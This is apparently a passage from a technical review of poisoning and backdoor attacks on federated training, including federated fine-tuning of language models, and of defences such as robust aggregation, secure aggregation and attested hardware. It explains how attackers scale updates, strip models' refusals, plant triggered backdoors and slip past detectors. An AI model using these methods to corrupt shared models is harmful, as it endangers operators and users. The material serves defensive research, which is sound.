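A single multiplied update was enough to plant a backdoor in either model without reducing accuracy on the main task. In the image experiment, the attacker had to multiply its update by 100, even though only ten of the 100 clients took part in each round, because the server divided the sum of the updates by the total number of clients. In the word predictor, a single update planted ten backdoors. Each worked at least 90 per cent of the time, and the predictor's accuracy on its main task fell by less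 than 1 per cent.

Poisoned data alone failed to plant a backdoor in a single round. Over 100 rounds of the image experiment, model replacement with 1 per cent of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20 per cent. In the Reddit experiment, model replacement with 0.01 per cent of users, or about eight people, had an average success rate of 50 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about how many users an attacker would need to match this by poisoning data. Its introduction gives 400, but its results section gives 2.5 per cent, which would be about 2,000.

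Bhagoji and colleagues attacked a clothing classifier trained by ten clients. Their single attacker wanted the model to label one photograph of a sandal as a sneaker, and multiplied the malicious part of its update by ten. After three rounds, the model gave the photograph the wrong label with high confidence but still performed well on other images. The same approach made a second model mispredict a chosen person's income from census data.

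A server could have caught this attacker by testing each client's model separately, since the attacker's model was much less accurate than the shared one. Bhagoji and colleagues then trained the attacker's model to look normal as well as to plant the error, and it passed their two checks in almost every round.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that this attack changes the answer to only one input and that the attacker must take part in every round to maintain it. The second limit would matter a great deal in a network of phones, where a client may never be selected again, but much less in a group of hospitals that all take part in every round.

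### What a cap on update size changes

Model replacement depends on sending a very large update. A server can prevent this by clipping every update to a maximum length C. With 100 clients, one attacker can then move the average by at most C/100 per round.

Suppose the cap C is 1 and the backdoor requires a change of length 0.5. The attacker then needs at least 50 capped updates that all point in the same direction. These could come from 50 compromised clients in one round, or from one client taking part in 50 rounds if honest training doesn't undo the change in between. On a network as large as the Reddit one, each user gets a turn roughly once every 830 rounds, so a single client would need about 41,500 rounds.

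Clipping doesn't help if a client can increase its weight in the average. Some servers weight each client by its number of examples. If a server uses the number a client reports without checking it, an attacker can report a larger one.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping combined with added noise, using 1,000 clients per round, and found that backdoors still worked when the attacker controlled at least 50 of them. Separately, they measured how large an update different backdoors needed, after multiplying by 80. Dividing by 80 gives the change needed in the shared model. With a cap of 15, each of 1,000 clients can contribute at most 0.015, so dividing the needed change by 0.015 gives a rough estimate of how many attackers each backdoor would require.

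| Sentence to plant | Length of multiplied update | Change needed in the model | Estimated attackers per 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| pasta from Astoria tastes delicious | 26.7 | 0.33 | 23 |
| pasta from Astoria is amazing | 37.3 | 0.47 | 32 |
| pasta from Astoria looks delicious | 45.7 | 0.57 | 39 |
| pasta from Astoria is delicious | 53.3 | 0.67 | 45 |
| pasta from Astoria is palatable | 89.5 | 1.12 | 75 |

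The estimates ignore the noise and the honest updates, but they are close to the 50 attackers in the experiment. They also show that a backdoor is easier to plant when the trigger contains a rare word or the answer is a common one.

Five of the ten sentences in the experiment needed longer updates than the cap of 15 allowed. A low enough cap or enough noise also stopped the other five, but greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

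### Removing a language model's refusals

More recent experiments fine-tune existing language models with LoRA, usually across about ten clients. With so few clients, an attacker's update makes up a large share of the average without being scaled up, which makes poisoned data much more effective.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten clients fine-tuning Llama3.1-8B over 100 rounds, with three clients selected at random each round. Honest clients trained on ordinary conversations and malicious ones on harmful answers. The researchers then sent the model harmful requests and scored the safety of its replies from 0 to 100, once by text pattern matching and once using a language model as judge. They also measured its general helpfulness on a ten-point scale.

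| Malicious clients | Safety, pattern matching | Safety, model as judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 75.8 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 60.8 | 20.8 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 51.7 | 14.8 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 45.8 | 7.7 | 3.3 |

Most of the damage came from the first two malicious clients. When two of the ten clients are malicious, about 53 per cent of rounds include at least one of them, and malicious updates make up at least a third of the average in those rounds. The result fits the earlier evidence that a little fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals.

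This attack is a form of sabotage, since it affects all users and needs no trigger, but it damages only the model's safety. Helpfulness didn't fall, so an operator who tested only helpfulness would see nothing wrong.

### Planting backdoors in a language model

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) tested five published backdoor methods on three models with about seven billion weights. All ten clients took part in each of 20 rounds. Up to four were malicious, and they multiplied their updates by only 1.2. The table shows the range of success rates under plain averaging, with the rates for inputs without the trigger in brackets.

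| Hidden behaviour | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply negatively | 44–92% (0–3%) | 18–52% (1–15%) | 7–38% (0%) |
| Refuse a normal request | 40–91% (0–1%) | 36–85% (0–1%) | 21–41% (0–4%) |
| Answer a harmful request | 43–57% (40–47%) | 28–38% (28–32%) | 38–46% (45–64%) |

The first two behaviours were backdoors, because they rarely appeared without the trigger. The harmful answers appeared about as often without the trigger as with it, so this attack mostly weakened the models' refusals for everyone.

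The success rates varied widely, and the models may have worked poorly. Chen and colleagues report that plain averaging produced a perplexity of about 256,000 on the main task. Perplexity normally measures how many tokens a model is effectively choosing between, so guessing at random from LLaMA 2's vocabulary would give only 32,000. Scores on the other measures of text quality were very low. If the models could barely produce usable text, the backdoors are less of a threat than the success rates suggest.

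The paper also says that backdoors succeed more often when clients have very different data, as hospitals with different patients might. But in its own measurements for LLaMA2-7B, the average success rate was lower when the clients' data differed most (56 per cent) than when it was nearly alike (73 per cent).

### Making the model less accurate

*Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary sabotage. Two malicious clients joined five honest ones to fine-tune models that sort text by topic. The attackers' program built a graph of which values in the honest updates tended to vary together, then used it to generate harmful updates with similar patterns. It also kept the harmful updates close to the honest ones in length and direction so that simple checks would accept them.

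| Model | Weights | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 67 million | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| Pythia | 160 million | 64.0% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | 68.3% | 53.9% |

These results are for questions from Yahoo! Answers. On news articles, accuracy fell by about 10, 26 and 5.8 per cent respectively. The damaged Qwen2.5 sometimes justified its mistakes fluently. For example, it put a business story about Walmart under world news and explained that Walmart operates globally.

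The attackers needed to see some of the honest clients' updates, so they would have to intercept other clients' messages or get help from someone at the server. All three models are also far smaller than typical chatbot models.

### The gap between LoRA's two matrices

To save bandwidth, clients in many systems send LoRA's two small matrices, A and B, without multiplying them. The server checks and averages all the As, does the same with the Bs, and only then multiplies the two averages. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called Gradient Assembly Poisoning that exploits this procedure.

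Checking A and B separately reveals little about their product. Suppose A is the column (1, 0) and B is the row (1, 0). Their product is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which changes the top-left weight. If B is (0, 1) instead, the product is [[0, 1], [0, 0]], which changes the top-right weight. Both versions of B have length 1, so both would pass a check on length.

Averaging adds a further complication. If two of ten clients are malicious, and the subscripts h and m stand for honest and malicious, the server computes

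(0.8A_h + 0.2A_m)(0.8B_h + 0.2B_m) = 0.64A_hB_h + 0.16A_hB_m + 0.16A_mB_h + 0.04A_mB_m

The attackers' own product has a weight of only 4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the server had averaged the products. But the two mixed terms, in which one matrix comes from honest clients and the other from attackers, have a combined weight of 32 per cent. A server that checked each client's product would still miss these terms, because their two factors come from different clients.

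The attackers first fine-tune a private copy of the model to find target matrices A and B that make it give the wrong answers they want. In each round, they send matrices that move the averages toward these targets while staying within the normal range of honest updates. Honest clients start the next round from the shifted averages, so the small shifts can add up.

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on five models with two malicious clients out of ten. The share of answers with openly malicious content rose from 1.4 to 6.6 per cent for LLaMA-7B and from 0.3 to 5.6 per cent for ChatGLM-6B. It rose less for LLaMA-33B, from 3.1 to 5.1 per cent, and stayed below 1 per cent for GPT-2. Three existing detectors caught almost none of the malicious clients.

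These effects are smaller than the paper's summary implies. The "over 800%" increase in errors is a rise from 0.8 to 7.6 per cent of LLaMA-7B's answers on geography and engineering. The introduction also reports that the similarity of LLaMA-13B's answers to the reference answers fell from 0.83 to 0.71, but in the results this score rises from 0.77 to 0.83.

The attack shows that checking A and B separately isn't enough. Dong and colleagues suggest checking their product too, which gives up some of LoRA's efficiency. The server would need to check the product of the averaged A and B, as well as each client's own product, to cover the mixed terms.

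### How many attackers are realistic?

In the experiments on language models, attackers controlled 20 to 50 per cent of the clients, which would be at least 200,000 phones in a network of a million. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that production systems are much harder to poison than such experiments suggest, because they have many clients and few of them are compromised.

This argument is convincing for phones if the server caps the size of updates. Without a cap, a small share of attackers can be enough. The eight Reddit users together would get only about one turn in 100 rounds, but a single turn was enough to overwrite the model. With a cap of C, a malicious share f of the clients in a round can move an equally weighted average by at most f × C. The table applies this to three invented cases.

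| Who is malicious | Share of clients | Most they can move the average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 phones out of a million | 0.01% | 0.0001 × C, on average |
| One hospital out of five | 20% | 0.2 × C |
| 25 machines that join 100 honest volunteers | 20% | 0.2 × C |

The hospital has 2,000 times as much influence as the 100 phones together, and it can use it in every round. The numbers in the language-model experiments are therefore fairly realistic for a small group of hospitals or banks. Such a group has other protections, because its members know each other, sign contracts and can investigate a suspicious update. An outsider would have to break into a member's systems or recruit an employee. But one break-in could be enough. A criminal who got into one bank might teach a shared fraud detector to ignore a certain kind of payment.

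Open volunteer training seems the most exposed, because anyone can join and one person can register many machines. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimated that a training machine costs $1.21 an hour, so renting the 25 machines in the table would cost about $30 an hour. The project could make this harder by checking identities or limiting new members' influence, but that would make it less open.

The researchers ran all the attacks described here in test federations they had set up, and none of the papers documents an attack on a deployed system. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy unchanged and may go unnoticed. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so an operator who discovered a backdoor would have no individual updates to examine and might never find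 out who planted it.

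## Can a server reject poisoned updates without reading private ones?

A server can use robust aggregation, which combines clients' updates with a rule that limits the influence of outliers, instead of averaging them. Most of these rules compare the updates with one another, so the server needs access to each one. But an update can reveal the client's training data, so secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server.

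### Why one attacker can control an average

Suppose five clients send changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50 for one weight, and the 50 comes from an attacker. The mean is 10.8 and the median is 1.0. The attacker can move the mean as far as they like by sending a more extreme number, but the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as most clients are honest.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no weighted sum of updates can withstand even one attacker who knows what the others sent. "Byzantine" participants are those that may send anything. In the example, the honest changes add up to 4.0, so an attacker who wants an average of −3 sends −19. Giving some clients less weight doesn't help unless the server gives the attacker none, which requires knowing who the attacker is.

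### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median takes the median separately for each weight. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Dropping one value from each end of the example leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.03.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one client's entire update. With n clients, of whom at most m are malicious, it works like this:

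1. For each update, find the n − m − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to them.
3. Use the update with the lowest total.

In the example, n is 5 and m is 1, so Krum scores each update by its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. These add up to 0.01 for each 1.0, 0.02 for 1.1 and 0.9, and about 4,792 for 50. Krum picks 1.0 because it has the lowest total.

When Krum scores an update, it ignores the updates farthest from it, because attackers could otherwise work together to get one of their own chosen. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers send 67 and 12. The average of all seven is 12, so 12 has the smallest total squared distance to the others, and a rule that counted every distance would pick it. Krum counts only the distances from each update to its three nearest neighbors, so it picks 1.0.

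| Rule | Malicious clients it tolerates | What its guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | – |
| Coordinate-wise median | Somewhat under half | Honest clients draw on the same kind of data, and their gradients aren't too lopsided |
| Trimmed mean | Up to the share trimmed from each end, which must be under half | The same kind of data, with very few extreme gradients |
| Krum | m, if n is greater than 2m + 2 | The same kind of data, and gradients with little noise |

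With ten clients, Krum can therefore tolerate three attackers. But its proof also requires the true gradient to be, in this case, more than nine times as long as the typical error in one client's estimate. Clients can reduce the error by using larger batches, but the condition is still likely to fail late in training, when the true gradient becomes small.

Krum also wastes the work of every client it doesn't pick. A common variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the best-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Its upper limits on MultiKrum's error are never worse than those for Krum and are better in realistic cases.

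These rules work well when their assumptions are true. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) split a set of handwritten digits at random among 40 machines, two of which trained on false labels. With plain averaging, the false labels reduced a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent. Accuracy was 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 per cent with the trimmed mean.

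### Honest clients who look like outliers

Real clients hold different kinds of data, so their honest updates can differ widely. If five honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, the mean is 4 but the median is 0. A model updated with the median learns nothing from the last two clients, which might be the only two hospitals that treat children.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this on handwritten digits. One test had no attackers, but some digits were much rarer than others and clients held different digits. In another, five of the 25 clients were malicious and all copied the same honest client's updates. The geometric median in the table is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

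| Rule | Accuracy with uneven data and no attackers | Accuracy when attackers copy an honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

Without attackers, Krum and the two medians learned the two or three most common digits and largely ignored the rest. Under the copying attack, they did worse than the plain mean they were supposed to improve on. To see why, suppose honest clients send 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, so the median is 10 and the mean is 6. If two attackers also send 0, the median falls to 0, but the mean falls only to 4.3. The server can't filter out the copies by their content, because they are identical to valid updates from honest clients.

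Centred clipping did much better. It starts with a guess at the average, such as the previous round's result. Any update farther from the guess than a set limit is moved back to that limit, and then the updates are averaged. With a guess of 1 and a limit of 1, the value 50 from the first example counts as 2, and the result is 1.2. Every client, including those in a minority, keeps some influence.

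Karimireddy and colleagues also propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. These averages differ less than the original updates, but one attacker can spoil a whole group. If four of 20 clients are attackers, groups of two can leave four of ten averages spoiled, and groups of three can leave four of seven, a majority. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky shuffle may not reduce the differences at all, and that attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. It recommends averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead.

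### What no rule can do

Suppose a server receives the updates 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 and knows that up to two clients may be malicious. The honest clients' average is 0 if malicious clients sent both 10s, but 6.7 if they sent two of the 0s. The server sees the same five numbers either way, so whatever algorithm it uses, its answer will be wrong by at least 3.3 in one of the two cases.

Yin and colleagues give a lower limit for the easier situation in which all honest clients draw on the same kind of data. Let α be the malicious share, k the number of examples per client, n the number of clients and d the number of weights. Apart from constant factors, the error of any method is at least

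α/√k + √(d/(kn))

The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more clients join, but the first term, the attackers' contribution, does not. Honest estimates vary by about 1/√k, so an attacker can shift an update by that much without standing out. With one weight, 100 examples per client and a tenth of the clients malicious, the first term is 0.01 whether there are a thousand clients or a million.

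More data per client reduces this term but doesn't remove real differences between clients. The lowest possible squared error is proportional to the malicious share times the average squared difference between honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues show that bucketing reaches this limit, and that training can still find the best model if the differences are mild or the model is large enough to fit everyone's data. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) uses a more realistic measure of difference, which can grow with the gradient, because the older measure fails even for simple linear regression.

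The median and trimmed mean may protect large models less well. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that under weak assumptions about the data, their worst-case error is √d times the best achievable, where d is the number of trainable weights. LLaMA2-7B with rank-32 LoRA has 16,777,216 trainable weights, so √d is 4,096. Real data is rarely that unfavourable, but a guarantee this loose is of little practical use.

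Attackers can also spread an attack over many rounds. Suppose honest updates to a weight vary by about 1 from round to round, and an attack shifts the result by 0.3 each time. No single round looks unusual, but after 100 rounds the attack has added up to 30, while random variation has typically added up to 10. Methods that use past updates can detect such a shift, but only if the same clients take part repeatedly.

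All these guarantees concern the model's overall accuracy, and Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors aside as an open problem.

### Filters for language models

Two recent defences look for features of malicious LoRA updates instead of distance from the average. Safe-FedLLM, from Tao and colleagues, trains a simple classifier, or probe, in advance on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. The probe takes as input the changes to one of LoRA's two matrices in the model's first layer. It uses only the direction of these changes, so shrinking an update doesn't hide it.

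The defence has three versions. The first scores every local training step, and the second scores only the client's final update. In the third, each client also trains a "shadow" copy of the LoRA matrices, which the server uses only for detection. The table shows the range of results on Llama3.1-8B when 20 to 50 per cent of clients are malicious.

| Version | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates flagged |
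|---|---|---|
| Every step | 97–100% | 5–18% |
| Final update | 100% | 3–17% |
| Shadow copy | 99–100% | 0–0.6% |

When 30 per cent of clients were malicious, the shadow version raised one safety score from 51.7 to 91.9, about the same as the score with no attackers. MultiKrum reached only 60.2, and the trimmed mean made no difference. On Qwen2.5-7B, the other two versions were less reliable. With one pair of datasets they scored about 70, while an older filter called DnC scored 81.

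The probe becomes less accurate as training continues, because honest updates drift away from the examples it learned from. In the first two versions, Tao and colleagues therefore fix each client's score after the first 20 of 100 rounds. A client that behaved well for 20 rounds could then attack without losing its good score. The shadow copy avoids drift, but it raises the memory needed from 21 to 41 gigabytes. It also relies on the client to train it honestly. A malicious client could train the shadow copy on harmless data and compute its real update from harmful data. The paper doesn't test attackers who know about the defence, and its malicious clients used different samples from the same datasets as the probe's training examples.

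FedGraph, from Chen and colleagues, relies on attackers with a shared goal tending to send updates that point the same way, while honest updates vary more. The server links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. It then describes each client by its position in this network, groups clients with similar positions and discards those outside the main group. This method requires most clients to be honest.

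In tests with four attackers among ten clients, FedGraph caught 95.5 per cent of malicious updates and flagged 2.3 per cent of honest ones. Two earlier filters caught 16 and 23 per cent and flagged about half of the honest updates. With 50 clients, comparing every pair made each round about 20 per cent longer.

FedGraph was less effective when there were fewer attackers. It caught a lone attacker only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that a lone attacker achieves little, since its backdoor worked only about 10 per cent of the time even under plain averaging. But with three attackers and a trigger based on the date, FedGraph caught 17 per cent of malicious updates, and the backdoor worked 34 per cent of the time, no less often than without a defence. Average detection fell to 85 per cent when clients' data differed strongly.

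Chen and colleagues tested attackers who used fewer clients or less poisoned data, but not attackers who deliberately made their updates less alike, which is the obvious response to a filter based on similarity. The 95.5 per cent figure therefore probably applies only to attackers who don't know about FedGraph.

All these filters need to read each client's update. *Thermo-FL* (Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement explicitly. Its system checks the size and direction of LoRA updates from small devices. The paper assumes an honest-but-curious server and treats encryption as a separate problem.

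### How secure aggregation hides the updates

Suppose one client wants to send 3 and another wants to send 5. They agree on a secret number, 7, called a mask, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 10 and −2, which add up to 8, the same as 3 + 5, because the mask cancels out.

Real protocols draw the masks at random from a fixed range, and sums wrap around at the end of that range, as hours do on a clock, so a masked value reveals nothing by itself. With more clients, every pair shares a mask. If a client loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel, so each client gives the others pieces of its secrets in advance, and enough of these pieces can be combined to remove the leftover masks. Google researchers published a practical version in 2017. With 1,024 clients sending about a million 16-bit numbers each, a client sent 1.73 times as much data as it would have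 without the protocol.

The protocol doesn't protect a client if the server secretly runs all the other clients, because the server can then subtract their updates from the sum. The sum can also leak data by itself, as the client attack on Pythia showed.

Secure aggregation also protects attackers, because the server sees only the sum of the updates. A sum of 8 could come from 3 and 5, or from 1,003 and −995. The server can't take a median, measure distances or run a probe on masked values. It also can't enforce a size limit, because it relies on each client to clip its own update, which a malicious client won't do. This makes model replacement, which depends on one enormous update, possible again.

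One compromise is to run secure aggregation in small groups and apply a robust rule to the group sums. Larger groups hide each client better but, as with bucketing, they let fewer attackers spoil a majority of the sums. With 1,000 clients in groups of ten, 51 attackers in different groups would be enough.

### Proving that an update is small

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A client can use one to show that its hidden update is no longer than the limit C.

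In one common design, the client splits its update into two shares and sends one to each of two servers. To send 5, it might give 12 to one and −7 to the other. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all clients, and adding the two totals gives the sum of all the updates. The servers also work together to check the client's proof that its update is valid, without either one seeing the update. Older exact methods multiplied the amount of data sent by 16 to 32. PINE, which a team largely from Apple published in 2023, adds only a few per cent for long updates.

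Clients must trust that the two servers won't combine their shares, and everyone must trust both servers to compute the sum correctly. A size limit stops only oversized updates, so attackers can still copy an honest client or plant a backdoor slowly, especially in a small group, where each client has more influence.

Centred clipping may suit this approach especially well. If the server publishes its guess at the average update, each client can clip its own update around that guess and prove that it did. The server then needs only the sum of the clipped updates. Centred clipping also held up well in the tests with uneven data.

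### Running a robust rule on hidden updates

Krum needs only the distances between updates, and cryptography can compute those without revealing the updates. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) does this with secret sharing. Each client splits its update into pieces that reveal nothing individually and gives them to the other clients, who calculate with the pieces. Each client also publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one update, so it can't hand out inconsistent pieces. The server uses the distances to choose which updates to include. Besides the distances, it learns only the sum of the chosen updates.

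The main overhead is communication. A rank-32 LoRA update for LLaMA2-7B is about 34 megabytes at two bytes per weight. In the simplest form of secret sharing, each piece is as large as the update, so a client would have to send 3.4 gigabytes per round to give one piece to each of 100 clients. *ByzSecAgg* uses a more compact form of sharing to reduce this. The number of distances between pairs of updates also grows, from 45 for ten clients to about 12.5 million for 5,000.

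Clients have to trust that not too many of the others will pool their pieces. The server usually learns the distances too in schemes like this, which could show, for example, which hospitals have similar patients. The hidden version of Krum also has all the weaknesses of the ordinary one, including poor results when honest clients differ. More complicated filters such as FedGraph would be harder to run this way.

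### Filtering inside attested hardware

Clients can instead encrypt their updates so that only an approved program in a protected processor can read them. The program could run any of the filters above, including FedGraph or a probe, and release only the combined update. Because it decrypts the updates inside the processor, it avoids most of the extra computation needed to work with values that stay hidden.

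Clients must then trust the chip's maker and the program, which they or an auditor should be able to inspect. They must also trust anyone with physical access to the machine, who could mount an attack such as TEE.fail. A group of hospitals could reduce the risk by renting the hardware from a company with no interest in their data.

### What Google and Apple have described

Google reported in 2023 that it had used differential privacy to train more than twenty language models for its Gboard phone keyboard, and that it had also used secure aggregation for two of them. In that report, Google didn't mention any proof that phones clip their updates. In 2025, Google described using attested processors to find new words that people type, but this gathers statistics and doesn't train a model.

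Apple described a similar combination in 2023 for learning which kinds of photos people take at which kinds of places. Each device adds noise to its report, and secure aggregation lets Apple see only the totals. During the pandemic, Apple and Google also built a system to collect statistics from exposure-notification apps. Two separate organisations ran the servers and checked a proof that each phone's report was valid. Those reports were far shorter and simpler than a model update.

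None of these accounts describes a median, Krum or a backdoor filter. With millions of phones, limiting the size of each update may be enough if the server can enforce the limit. A few hospitals can't rely on a size limit, but they could appoint an auditor to inspect their updates if they are willing to let the auditor learn something about their patients.
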